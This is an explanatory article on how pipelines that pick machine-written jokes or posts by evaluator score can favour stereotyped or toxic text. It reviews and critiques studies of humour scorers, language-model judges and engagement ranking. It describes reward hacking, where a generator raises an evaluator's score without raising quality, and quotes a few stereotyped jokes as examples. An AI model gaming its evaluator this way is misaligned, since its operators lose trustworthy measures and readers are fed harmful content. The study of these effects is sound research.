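# Feedback loops between text generators and evaluators that reward harmful content

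## How text pipelines are optimised for engagement

Many systems that publish machine-written text use a language model to generate several versions, score each with a second model that predicts how an audience would react, and publish the version with the highest score. Such a pipeline can write jokes, advertisements, headlines or social media posts without a human editor. If the scoring model rates stereotyped, abusive or false text above harmless text, the pipeline may publish more of this harmful text, even though nobody asked for it at any step.

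Discussions of this risk tend to conflate three claims: that scoring models favour harmful text, that picking the top-scored version raises the share of harmful text in the output, and that this effect grows when the pipeline runs again on its own output. Evidence for any one of these claims does not settle the other two, and the reason is easier to see when each stage of the pipeline is considered separately.

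### One joke, from prompt to publication

The pipeline starts with a prompt. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, gave language models the opening of a joke and told them to complete it in under 50 words and make the whole thing funny. Suppose the opening is "My wife has just got her pilot's licence." (This joke is invented, and so are its endings and their scores.)

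The prompt goes to the generator, the language model that writes the candidate texts. The model writes one piece of text at a time and picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different ending on each run. Dogra and colleagues collected five candidate endings for each of 10,000 openings from each of six openly available models.

Each candidate then goes to the evaluator, a model that takes in a text and returns a score. In this study the evaluator was a network trained to predict the votes that jokes had received on a Reddit forum. Its target was log(upvotes + 1), a scale on which the step from 9 upvotes to 99 counts as much as the step from 99 to 999. For the pilot joke the result might look like this:

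| Ending | Humour score | Stereotype probability |
|---|---|---|
| She says the paperwork was harder than the flying. | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| She now tells me to put my seat upright before dinner. | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| She can land in fog. She still can't park the car. | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| The dog has started taking the train. | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Our arguments end with her asking me to remain seated. | 0.83 | 0.09 |

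Selection keeps the ending with the highest humour score, so the reader gets the one about parking. This step is usually called best-of-n selection, here with n = 5. The right-hand column comes from a separate detector that a researcher might run afterwards, and the selection step does not use it. Some pipelines also retrain the generator on the winning joke.

### What the score stands for

An evaluator needs examples of success to learn from, and the cheapest examples are engagement signals: recorded audience reactions that stand in for quality. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and concluded that ranking by predicted engagement does keep people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram moved test users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent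 fell by 20% and 10% on average over three months. (The ordinary feeds in that comparison contained more than engagement predictions, so the figures are not a clean measure of engagement ranking alone.)

Clicks are plentiful but give little information. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that a reader clicks before reading, sometimes only to find out what the item is. A click on the pilot joke therefore doesn't show whether the ending was any good. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported fewer clicks at first and better retention later.

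Dwell time, the time a reader spends on an item, is useful because every reader produces it. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) cites a study of a joke-sharing app whose users voted on only about 2 of every 100 jokes they opened, which is why the app's researchers turned to dwell time. However, dwell time does not show why a reader stayed. A reader may linger over a joke because it is funny or because it makes no sense, and people also give in to the temptation to watch things they would not defend later.

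Upvotes and likes are more deliberate, but on that app's figures they would miss the reaction to 98 of every 100 jokes. They also don't record why someone approved. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the artist, the ceremony or the dress. Similarly, an upvote on the parking joke doesn't show whether the user liked the stereotype or the timing.

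Replies and shares take more effort still, and a reply can be angry. Milli and colleagues used data on millions of Twitter users to estimate how likely a user is to value a tweet, given how the user reacts to it. They anchored these estimates by assuming that a user who clicks "See less often" does not value the tweet. They found that a retweet was better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply better than a click. The ordering is plausible, but it depends on that assumption.

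Platforms collect ratings by asking people directly. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

All of these signals can miss the people whom harmful text drives away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a mathematical treatment of engagement, shows that a platform which averages engagement over its current users cannot distinguish a change that pleases everyone from one that drives some people away and keeps the rest on the platform for longer. For example, readers insulted by the jokes on a forum may stop visiting it, and so stop voting on them.

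### One objective, and no term for harm

Dogra and colleagues write the goal of a standard humour pipeline as

j* = argmax H(j), for j in J

In words: choose the text j that maximises H(j). H is the evaluator's score, J is the set of all jokes that begin with the given opening, and j* is the winner. No pipeline can search all of J, so the practical version searches the handful of candidates that the generator happened to write. On social platforms H is itself a sum. The core of a ranking formula, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is typically a weighted combination of predicted reactions, such as

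H(j) = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(reply) + …

A single-objective pipeline selects or trains on only one such score. Harm is absent from the formula, so it can affect the choice only through H. In the example, the parking joke wins by 0.03, and it would win by the same margin if the detector's score were 0.08 instead of 0.88. The outcome depends on the scoring advantage, which is how much higher, or how much more often, the evaluator rates harmful text than comparable harmless text. The pipeline will tend to prefer harmful text if this advantage is positive and to filter it out if the advantage is negative, even if nobody designed it to do either.

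Designers can also build a penalty for harm into H. The ranking code that X (formerly Twitter) released predicts 15 kinds of reaction, and the trade publication PPC Land lists blocks, mutes and reports among them. Giving those predictions a negative weight lowers the ranking of text that readers object to, but it does little about a stereotype that readers enjoy, since people rarely report a joke they laughed at. Cunningham and colleagues found that most large platforms also give substantial weight to separate quality scores, so a single objective describes a simple joke generator better than it describes a large social feed.

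### Stereotypes and toxicity as measurements

Researchers need to measure harm numerically to find out whether a pipeline favours it. Stereotypicality is how strongly a detector or rater judges a text to rely on a fixed belief about a social group, such as a gender, profession, race or religion. Toxicity is how abusive or hateful a detector or rater judges a text to be. The harmful share of a system is the fraction of its outputs that a detector or rater marks as stereotyped, toxic or deceptive, and this figure means little unless the detector or rater is named.

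For years the usual toxicity detector was Google's Perspective API, an online service that scores comments. Its standard model picks out "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comments" likely to make people leave a discussion, according to the forum software Discourse. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Google is closing it, and the last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Later studies will have to use other instruments, of which there are two main kinds.

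A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people, or sometimes another program, have labelled as toxic or not. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. For each new text, it returns a probability, and a cut-off, often 0.5, turns that probability into a label. Moving the cut-off changes the share of the same texts labelled toxic. The training examples also determine what the label means. Dogra and colleagues measured toxicity with a classifier trained on machine-written examples of implicit hate speech, which is a narrower category than rudeness.

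A prompted rater is a general-purpose language model given instructions but no special training for the task. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostile posts about AI, researchers gave eight such models a definition of toxicity and rules for borderline cases, and each model answered yes or no. They chose one rater by comparing the answers with human labels. Only 14.6% of the human-labelled posts were toxic, so a rater that always answered "no" would have been about 85% accurate. The researchers therefore relied on measures that such a rater would fail. Dogra and colleagues restricted the model's output so that it could return only one of three labels (not toxic, mild or severe).

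The two instruments can give very different results. On the same set of jokes, averaged over six generators, the classifier of Dogra and colleagues marked 70.92% as toxic and their prompted rater marked 34.62%. Strictness alone does not explain the gap, because the classifier rated Mistral Small 24B the most toxic generator and OLMo-2 13B the least, while the prompted rater did the reverse. For stereotypes the two averages were close, at 54.9% and 57.79%, though the instruments may not have flagged the same jokes.

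Trained classifiers also disagree with one another. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) ran four of them on the same model responses and computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two labellers always agree. Kappa was below 0.20 in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of this disagreement is expected because the classifiers come from benchmarks with different purposes. One looks for hate speech, for instance, and another for compliance with a dangerous request. But people use all four to answer the general question of whether an output is harmful.

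*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that models and people differ most on texts that also divide people, so some of the disagreement comes from the texts themselves. Other errors are systematic. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that, in 1.25 million crowd-labelled news comments, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. This kind of error matters more here than random noise because a model could mistake jokes that address the reader for toxic ones. If those jokes also scored well for humour, a study would report a link between toxicity and funniness that human readers would not confirm.

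### Four arrangements that share the name "loop"

Strictly speaking, a closed loop is a process in which the output selected in one round changes the generator, the evaluator or the audience in the next. Writers on the subject use the term more loosely.

The pipeline described so far uses one-pass selection. The generator writes five endings, the evaluator scores them, and the pipeline outputs the highest-scoring one without changing either model. Dogra and colleagues describe a "bias amplification loop" between generators and evaluators, but their experiment used one-pass selection, keeping the best of five completions and feeding nothing back. It can therefore show that an evaluator favours harmful jokes, but not that this preference builds up from one joke to the next.

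Revision against a judge happens at run time. The generator receives the parking joke with its score of 0.94 and perhaps a comment, then writes a new version, which the evaluator scores. The feedback loop runs through the prompt, which carries each draft and its score into the next attempt. The weights of both models stay fixed, so anything the generator learns about what the evaluator scores highly is lost when the task ends, unless someone stores it.

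Retraining the generator on winners makes the change last. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a method called rejection fine-tuning for sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two candidates for each prompt. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by another language model with different personas, each chose one. The researchers discarded the loser and trained the generator on the majority's choice by minimising

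L = −log π(winner | prompt)

where π is the probability that the generator assigns to a text, averaged over all the prompts. Lowering L makes the winning text, and text like it, more probable next time. The name for keeping preferred outputs as training data is curation. In the joke example, the generator would start to produce more endings like the one about parking before any selection took place.

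The operator can also retrain the evaluator by publishing the winning jokes, collecting new votes and fitting the evaluator to them. But readers vote only on jokes that the old evaluator selected. The line about the seat before dinner was never shown to them, so if the evaluator underrated it, the new data contain no correction. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem on real platforms, where the items users saw are a poor guide to how quality and engagement relate in general, because the ranking had already filtered them. The audience may also change as readers who dislike the selected jokes leave and new ones arrive.

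### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without raising the quality that the score stands for. It is possible because evaluators are approximate. The humour scorer of Dogra and colleagues reached a correlation of about 0.5 with real votes on jokes outside its training set, which leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in votes unexplained. If the scorer overrated endings made of two short sentences, retraining the generator on top-scored jokes would fill its output with such endings and raise scores without making the jokes funnier. Selection without retraining can produce a milder version of this effect, since the top-scored of many candidates is often one that the evaluator has overrated. The parking joke may be a different case. If readers do laugh at it more, its score is a correct measure of funniness and there is no reward hacking; the problem is that the objective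 counts only funniness. A more accurate evaluator would then stop overrating the short endings but still select the parking joke.

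## Why evaluators score harmful text higher

A high score for the parking joke may reflect voters' real taste or an evaluator error, such as a learned preference for the word "wife". A general-purpose language model used as a judge usually has no special training on votes, but it has learned about what becomes popular from a great deal of text. Its scores can also reflect either real taste or error.

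### Learning from votes

The humour scorer of Dogra and colleagues follows a method from *The rJokes Dataset* (Weller and Seppi, 2020). Weller and Seppi downloaded posts made between 2008 and 2019 on r/Jokes, a Reddit forum with more than 17 million members at the time, and kept 573,335 jokes in English. Forum members vote jokes up or down.

The votes are very uneven. Half of the jokes had 5 upvotes or fewer, nine in ten had 103 or fewer, and the most popular had 136,353. *Humor Detection* (2019), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, counted a joke as funny if it had at least about 200 upvotes. For the larger dataset, they had models predict the votes on a logarithmic scale. They also dropped jokes from before 2016, when the forum was too small for scores to be comparable. That left 432,457 jokes, on which they further trained three existing language models.

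A model that minimises squared error on such data moves towards the average log score of jokes with similar wording. The scoring advantage of harmful jokes, A, then has two parts:

A = (V_harmful − V_harmless) + (E_harmful − E_harmless)

V is the average log score that r/Jokes gave each group of comparable jokes, and E is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates that group's score. The first bracket is the audience's taste. The second is the difference in the evaluator's error between the two groups, which is zero if it is equally wrong about both, so an evaluator can be inaccurate without being biased. Weller and Seppi's best model, with a correlation of 0.474, was about as accurate as Dogra and colleagues' scorer. Some of the unexplained variation probably depends on when someone posted the joke and who was online, which no model could infer from the text.

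Weller and Seppi did not test whether offensive jokes received more votes, so their paper doesn't establish whether the first bracket is positive or negative. It does show that the evaluator trains on many jokes about social groups. In every year from 2012 to 2015, the three names that jokes mentioned most were American, Mexican and God. Most of the jokes with negative sentiment were too explicit to print in the paper. But a kind of joke can be common without being popular with voters. The dataset also leaves out posts that users or moderators had deleted. If moderators deleted the most abusive jokes, the evaluator had few examples to teach it that the forum rejects them.

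Weller and Seppi write that the jokes represent only a group of several million Reddit users, not the human race. The dataset contains the text, score and date of each joke but nothing about the voters. The score also hides disagreement, because Reddit subtracts downvotes from upvotes. A joke with 900 upvotes and 300 downvotes scores 600, which is higher than a joke with 500 upvotes and no downvotes. An evaluator trained on these scores cannot learn that 300 people downvoted the first joke.

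### Language models as judges

A developer who has no audience votes can ask a language model which text an audience would like. The model's knowledge of audiences comes from its general training, first on large amounts of internet text and then to be helpful and avoid harm. These two stages may have conflicting effects on how it judges toxic text.

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested this on human-written posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit, using OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each trial, a model received 100 posts drawn at random from a platform's pool of 5,000 and picked the ten it ranked highest. It had only the first 200 characters of each post, without author names or counts of likes or replies, so any preference had to come from the model and the prompt.

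The researchers tested six versions of the prompt that differed in only one sentence. In the "neutral" version, that sentence was "Rank these posts." The "engaging" version read "Recommend posts that would generate the most engagement (likes, shares, comments)", and the "informative" version asked for posts that were informative and educational. The other three asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral or provoke debate. Three models, three platforms and six prompts made 54 conditions, with 100 trials each. The paper's headline figure of 540,000 selections is the number of posts shown; the models made 5,400 rankings and chose 54,000 posts.

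Pagan and colleagues scored every post with Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier whose output runs from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the average toxicity of the pool from the average toxicity of the chosen posts. A positive figure in this table means that the model chose posts more toxic than the pool:

| Model | "Engaging" prompt | "Informative" prompt | Average of all six prompts |
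|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 | −0.014 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 | +0.017 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.028 | −0.055 | +0.002 |

All three models chose more toxic posts when the prompt asked for engagement and less toxic ones when it asked for information. Claude had both the highest value in any single condition (+0.188, for engaging posts on Twitter/X) and the lowest (−0.149, for informative posts on Reddit). GPT-4o Mini's results varied much less from prompt to prompt.

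This reversal suggests that the models can recognise toxicity, because a model that could not distinguish toxic posts from others would not choose them under one instruction and avoid them under another. Pagan and colleagues suggest that Claude and Gemini have learned to associate mildly toxic language with engagement, which fits the pattern. However, they did not compare the models' choices with the engagement the posts actually received, so the study cannot show whether the association is correct.

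The overall effect is small by the usual standards. The researchers converted each difference into R², the share of the variation in a feature associated with whether a model chose the post. For toxicity, R² averaged 0.017, which corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between chosen posts and the pool. The difference was statistically significant in 41 of the 54 conditions. For polarisation, another classifier's rating of how divisive the post was, R² averaged 0.055, and the difference was significant in 53 conditions.

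But that average includes prompts that nobody would use to maximise engagement. The pool's mean toxicity across the three platforms was about 0.13, so an increase of 0.138 means that the posts Claude chose as "engaging" were, on average, roughly twice as toxic as the pool. The increase is about half of the pool's standard deviation, which is considerable for a one-sentence instruction.

The wording had much less influence on polarisation. Chosen posts were more polarised than the pool by 0.157 under the "engaging" prompt, 0.149 under the "informative" prompt and 0.208 under the "neutral" prompt. Asking for informative posts therefore removed toxic posts but not divisive ones. The "popular" prompt, which asked for posts likely to go viral, led to less polarised and more cheerful choices than the "engaging" prompt, though a developer might treat the two as synonyms.

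These figures do not strictly measure a scoring advantage, because the toxic posts in the pool may also have differed from the others in topic. News and social issues, for example, were over-represented among the chosen posts. Pagan and colleagues trained a second set of models to predict which posts the language models would choose, and toxicity was the third most important predictor, after polarisation and topic. Toxicity therefore seems to matter in its own right, though the method cannot rule out some overlap between the three. The researchers also warn that updates by the providers may change the results.

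The evidence on accuracy is more direct for humour than for ranking posts. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir had seven professional joke writers rate 80 short texts by how funny typical American adults would find them. An off-the-shelf language model agreed substantially with the experts. But the experts agreed only moderately with one another, with correlations between pairs from 0.24 to 0.77, and the final ratings came from three of the more generous experts. A model that matches such a panel may still be poor at predicting what a particular audience finds funny.

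### Asking people what is funny and what is offensive

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, asked people to rate humour and offence separately, which is more direct than using votes or predictions of votes. Their dataset, HaHackathon, has 8,000 tweets and 2,000 jokes from the forums r/jokes and r/cleanjokes. Twenty Americans aged 18 to 70 judged each text. If they thought the text was meant to be humorous, they rated how funny it was from 1 to 5. They also rated how offensive it was, where "offensive" meant that it attacked people for belonging to a group or would upset many readers.

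Raters did not find offensive texts funnier. The correlation between humour and offence was −0.156 overall. Among tweets it was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Among Reddit jokes it was −0.42, a fairly strong tendency to rate offensive jokes as less funny. If voters on r/Jokes agreed with these raters, the first bracket in the formula would be negative, and an evaluator's higher scores for offensive jokes would be wrong.

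There are reasons to doubt that readers of r/Jokes feel the same way as HaHackathon's raters. The raters were recruited from an online panel and had to judge every text in a batch of 100, including texts they would normally have scrolled past. Readers of r/Jokes choose to be there and can leave if they dislike its humour. The sample of jokes was also unusual. To make sure it contained offensive material, Meaney and colleagues picked 1,000 jokes that mocked a social group and another 1,000 that mentioned such a group without mocking it. The correlation of −0.42 therefore describes a set that probably contains far more insults than an ordinary day on the forum.

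The raters also disagreed about what was funny. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.124 for humour ratings and 0.518 for offence. With so little agreement, the average humour rating depends heavily on which 20 people gave the ratings, though it is steadier than any single rating.

Some of the differences follow age and gender. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed about 121,600 of the ratings by group. Women gave lower humour ratings to texts that were offensive in general. Men's humour ratings had almost no relationship to general offence and fell only when a text offended them personally. The link between offence and lower humour ratings also grew stronger with age. People aged 26 to 40 gave the highest humour ratings, and the two youngest groups reported the least personal offence.

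Two jokes from that study show what this can do to a ranking. One was a sexual joke about Japanese women, which women rated 1.0 for humour and men rated 2.2. The other had two condoms walking past a gay bar, and women gave it 2.6 and men 1.6. In an audience that is half men, the first joke averages 1.6 and the second 2.1. In an audience that is 80% men, the first averages 1.96 and the second 1.80, so the order reverses. An evaluator could predict each audience perfectly and still pick a different joke for each. (The researchers chose these examples because men and women disagreed about them, so most jokes would not change places so easily.)

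Raters also disagree about which joke is the harmful one. Women rated the joke about Japanese women 4.2 for offence and men rated it 1.3, but women rated the gay bar joke 0.85 and men rated it 2.4. A study that relies on a single toxicity detector has to adopt one of these views, usually without reporting which.

HaHackathon also contains direct evidence of evaluator error. Dozens of research teams trained models to predict the offence ratings, and the ten best systems made some of their largest mistakes on ironic jokes. In one riddle, the question was why black people eat fried chicken and the answer was that it tastes good. Models tended to predict that jokes like this were highly offensive, but the human raters disagreed. The models probably relied on the set-up, which looks like the start of a racist joke, and failed to account for a punchline that does not complete it. A humour evaluator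 could similarly reward a familiar stereotyped set-up whatever follows, but the HaHackathon results do not show whether any does.

### Violations that seem harmless

People rate offensive jokes as less funny, yet many successful jokes are at somebody's expense. Benign violation theory, which the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010, offers an explanation. According to the theory, people find something funny when they see it as wrong or threatening and, at the same time, as harmless. A joke is dull if it contains no violation and upsetting if the violation feels real.

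One joke that fits this well got the top score from all of Toplyn and Amir's final three raters. The joke is that couples who laugh together stay together, unless they are laughing because one of them just fell off the roof. Falling off a roof is a serious accident, but the couple isn't real and the fall takes up half a sentence. The joke would be much less funny to someone whose husband had just fallen off a roof.

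The parking joke works in a similar way. It insults the wife, and a reader who takes the insult as affectionate teasing may laugh. A woman who has heard all her life that women can't park is less likely to see it as harmless. The responses of men in the HaHackathon data are consistent with the theory, because a violation reduced their amusement when it hurt them personally but did little to reduce it when aimed at someone else.

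If the theory is right, stereotypes and offence are different quantities and can relate to humour in opposite ways. A stereotype detector identifies a possible violation, while an offence rating shows that a particular reader did not find the violation harmless. The same people could therefore laugh more at mildly stereotyped jokes than at neutral ones, yet rate offensive jokes as less funny. An evaluator trained on the votes of readers who see a stereotype as harmless would score jokes containing it higher than neutral ones, and those scores would accurately reflect the readers' preferences.

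The theory explains why a joke was funny better than it predicts whether one will be. Unless researchers separately measure whether readers find a violation harmless, they can call any joke that succeeds benign and any joke that fails too threatening. HaHackathon's question about personal offence comes close to such a measure, but raters answered it after rating the humour, and those who disliked a joke may have been quicker to call it offensive. That would produce part of the negative correlation even if offence did not make the jokes less funny.

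### Clicking on a post and wanting to see it

People also react to things they would rather not have seen, so an evaluator can be entirely accurate about an audience's behaviour but wrong about its preferences.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for users with those the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order, and asked the users about both. The engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged content and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said this content made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected for them.

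The study is relevant to the language models that chose toxic posts when asked for engagement. Twitter's ranking learned from real reactions, so if it favours hostile tweets, a language model that predicts hostile tweets will get reactions may be right. The match is loose, since hostility towards political opponents can be polite and a toxic post need not be political. Twitter's ranking also used much more than a tweet's wording, such as who wrote it and whom the reader followed. The audit therefore shows what the whole ranking system did, but not how much higher the system would have scored a hostile tweet than a friendly one by the same author.

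Even so, the difference between what people click on and what they want changes what counts as an error. In the formula above, V stood for votes, and an evaluator with no error would reproduce whatever the votes rewarded. If people engage with hostile tweets they do not want, the target is wrong, and more clicks will only make the evaluator better at predicting it. When the researchers explored a ranking based on what users said they wanted, angry and hostile content decreased.

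Jokes may be less exposed to this problem than political tweets, because people presumably upvote jokes they enjoyed. But one reader's upvote still doesn't show what anyone else prefers, including the person the joke is about.

### Toxic accounts and toxic posts

If toxic text reliably attracted engagement, it should do so both within a single account's posts and across accounts. Hashemi and Macy (2026) examined both in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. They studied Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X on which every user is a language model agent that chooses for itself when to post, like, reply or follow. Their data covered 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024. They counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective API scored it above 0.5, and an account as toxic if it had at least one such post. About 31% of the accounts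 were toxic by this definition.

Toxic accounts received more engagement per post (the sum of likes, views and comments) than the others. The difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, but with so many accounts it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Taken alone, this seems to support the idea that toxicity is rewarded.

Hashemi and Macy found a different result when they compared posts by the same account. For 80% of the toxic accounts, non-toxic posts received slightly more engagement than toxic ones, while for the other 20%, toxic posts received far more. So most of these accounts did not gain engagement from being toxic, and something else probably made them popular.

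Toxic accounts may have higher engagement simply because they post more. Suppose every post, from any account, has a 1% chance of being toxic. An account with 10 posts then has about a 10% chance of being labelled toxic, while an account with 220 posts, roughly the average on Chirper, has about an 89% chance. Accounts that post more may also collect more followers and views, in which case toxic accounts would have higher engagement even if no reader cared about toxicity. Hashemi and Macy describe their study as descriptive and do not claim to have found the cause.

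An evaluator trained on these posts might still learn to predict higher engagement for toxic ones. In an invented example, toxic posts get 1 point less engagement than harmless ones in 80% of toxic accounts and 10 points more in the other 20%. Averaged over accounts, toxicity raises engagement by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. An evaluator given only the text would apply this average to every account and overrate toxic posts from most of them. If it also learned from differences between accounts, it might attribute to toxic wording engagement that was due to having more followers.

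Chirper's audience consists of language models, so it is weak evidence about how people react. It more closely resembles El and Zou's use of simulated readers to choose between drafts, because in both cases one language model writes and others react. On Chirper, reactions did not generally favour an author's toxic posts over its harmless ones, although they strongly did for a minority of accounts.

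## Whether harmful jokes are scored as funnier

Dogra and colleagues tested directly whether evaluators favour harmful jokes newly written by another model. Six language models finished thousands of jokes, and the researchers measured each result for humour, stereotyping and toxicity. Harmful jokes got slightly higher humour scores on average. The size of the difference varies greatly across the paper's results, and one set doesn't show it.

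### Building the test

The researchers began with Weller and Seppi's collection of Reddit jokes and used a trained classifier to pick out the stereotyped ones. They removed the punchlines, ran the classifier again on the set-ups, discarded any it flagged, and sampled 10,000 of the rest. Any stereotype in a finished joke should then come from the generator's ending, not the prompt.

These set-ups are neutrally worded, but the researchers chose them because each one originally led to a stereotyped punchline, giving the models an opportunity to write another. The finding that about 55% of the completed jokes were stereotyped therefore doesn't show how often these models use stereotypes when someone simply asks for a joke. Some generators may also have repeated original punchlines that were in their training data.

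The six generators were OLMo 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Each model completed every set-up five times, producing 300,000 jokes in total. The researchers then told the models to imitate each of 50 comedians, which added about 15 million more.

A prompted language model and the humour scorer trained on Reddit votes both rated how funny the jokes were. The language model labelled each joke "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious", and also rated its stereotyping (not, subtle or strong) and toxicity (not, mild or severe).

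The paper's hypothesis is that the partial derivative ∂H/∂M is positive, where H is the humour score and M is the amount of stereotyping or toxicity. This means that the score rises if a joke becomes more harmful and nothing else about it changes. Testing this would require pairs of jokes that differ only in the harmful element. The researchers instead compared jokes that differed in many ways, so their results show an association.

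### A difference of about one upvote

For the main comparison, Dogra and colleagues kept only the completion with the highest humour score for each set-up. They then averaged the scores of these winners at each level of harm:

| | Not | Subtle or mild | Strong or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 0.834 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| Toxicity | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.900 |

Both rows rise by about 7% from the lowest level to the highest, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the score is a logarithm of upvotes. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the scorer's typical error of 0.68 fits the spread of votes on the forum much better if the base is 10. In that case, a score of 0.834 corresponds to 5.8 upvotes and 0.891 to 6.8, so the strongly stereotyped jokes gain about one upvote. With natural logarithms, they would gain even less.

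Even a small average difference in score can change which joke a pipeline publishes, since the top two candidates may have very close scores. The paper doesn't report how much the five scores for a single set-up usually vary, which would be useful to know.

The abstract claims a larger effect, a gain of 10% to 21% in mean humour score. The lower figure roughly matches the stereotype result for one generator, OLMo 2 13B, whose average rose from 0.857 to 0.937, or 9%. The upper figure has to come from the toxicity results:

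| Generator | Not toxic | Mildly toxic | Severely toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.934 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.817 | 0.815 | 0.877 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.903 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.843 | 1.014 | 0.879 |

Mistral Small's mildly toxic jokes scored about 20% higher than its non-toxic ones (1.014 against 0.843). No other cell shows an increase close to that, and none shows 21%. Mistral Small's severely toxic jokes scored only 4% higher than its non-toxic ones, and for three of the other five generators, mildly toxic jokes scored slightly lower than non-toxic ones. The 1.014 average probably also comes from few jokes, because the overall average for mild toxicity (0.863) is lower than the unweighted average of the six models (0.873), as it would be if this cell had little weight.

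The direction of the difference is the more dependable result. For all six generators, strongly stereotyped winners scored 4% to 9% higher than non-stereotyped ones, and severely toxic winners scored 4% to 8% higher than non-toxic ones. The six results are not independent, since they share the same set-ups and scorer, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

*This joke is [MASK]* (2022) suggests how a humour model could learn to reward offence. It looked for the training examples that most influenced a humour detector's verdict on each of 50 test texts. When a fine-tuned detector judged a text humorous, the ten most influential examples had an average offence score of 1.39, compared with 0.64 for the training set as a whole. For texts it judged not humorous, the figure was 0.45. The detector had apparently learned to treat offence as a sign of a joke. Part of the gap may arise because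 the jokes in the training set were more offensive than the other texts. Recognising a joke is also a different task from rating how funny it is.

### Winners from different set-ups

Dogra and colleagues call their comparison an implicit matched-pair analysis. Each set-up has several endings, so differences in the quality of the set-ups should cancel out. They take the result to suggest that stereotypes cause the higher scores.

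That reasoning would hold if the comparison were between endings of the same set-up, but it uses only the winning ending from each. In the pilot example, the ending about parking enters the stereotyped group with its score of 0.94, and the four harmless endings drop out. The jokes in the harmless group come from other set-ups, where a harmless ending won. If set-ups about wives and husbands score higher than set-ups about dentists and also attract more stereotypes, the premise alone could produce a difference in scores between the groups.

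The scorer's training makes this problem worse. The researchers trained it on a random 80% of the same collection of Reddit jokes that supplied the set-ups, and they don't mention removing the jokes whose set-ups they used. Unless they did, the training data included about four in five of those set-ups, along with the votes that the original jokes received. The score for a new ending might therefore partly reflect how popular the original joke was.

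Comparing only winners can also make a wider spread of scores look like a higher average. Suppose that harmless endings always score 0.85, while stereotyped endings score 0.75 half the time and 0.95 the other half. Both kinds average 0.85, but a stereotyped ending beats harmless ones only when it scores 0.95, so stereotyped winners appear to be 0.10 better. A pipeline that publishes winners would publish more stereotypes in this case, even though adding a stereotype lowers the score as often as it raises it.

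The researchers could run a stronger test on the jokes they already have. For each set-up with both stereotyped and harmless endings, they could subtract the average score of the harmless endings from that of the stereotyped ones, then average these differences over all such set-ups.

### Stereotypes about race, gender, religion and work

For one generator, OLMo 2 13B, the paper breaks the jokes down by the subject of the stereotype. Two of the groups contain no stereotypes. "Neutral" jokes mention a subject such as gender or race without stereotyping it, and "unrelated" jokes don't mention these subjects at all. The last column in this table gives the share of each group that the prompted rater called hilarious, worked out from a chart in the paper.

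| Kind of joke | Mean humour score | Rated hilarious |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.780 | 70% |
| Religion stereotype | 0.747 | 77% |
| Neutral | 0.746 | 74% |
| Profession stereotype | 0.678 | 61% |
| Unrelated | 0.669 | 78% |
| Race stereotype | 0.612 | 77% |

Neutral jokes are the fairest comparison because they have the same subjects as the stereotyped jokes. Of the four kinds of stereotype, only gender stereotypes made jokes score clearly higher than neutral ones, by 0.034. Jokes with religion stereotypes scored about the same as neutral jokes, and those with profession and race stereotypes scored lower, race by 0.134. Neutral jokes also scored 0.077 higher than unrelated ones, which suggests that the scorer may be rewarding jokes about people and groups, whether or not they contain a stereotype.

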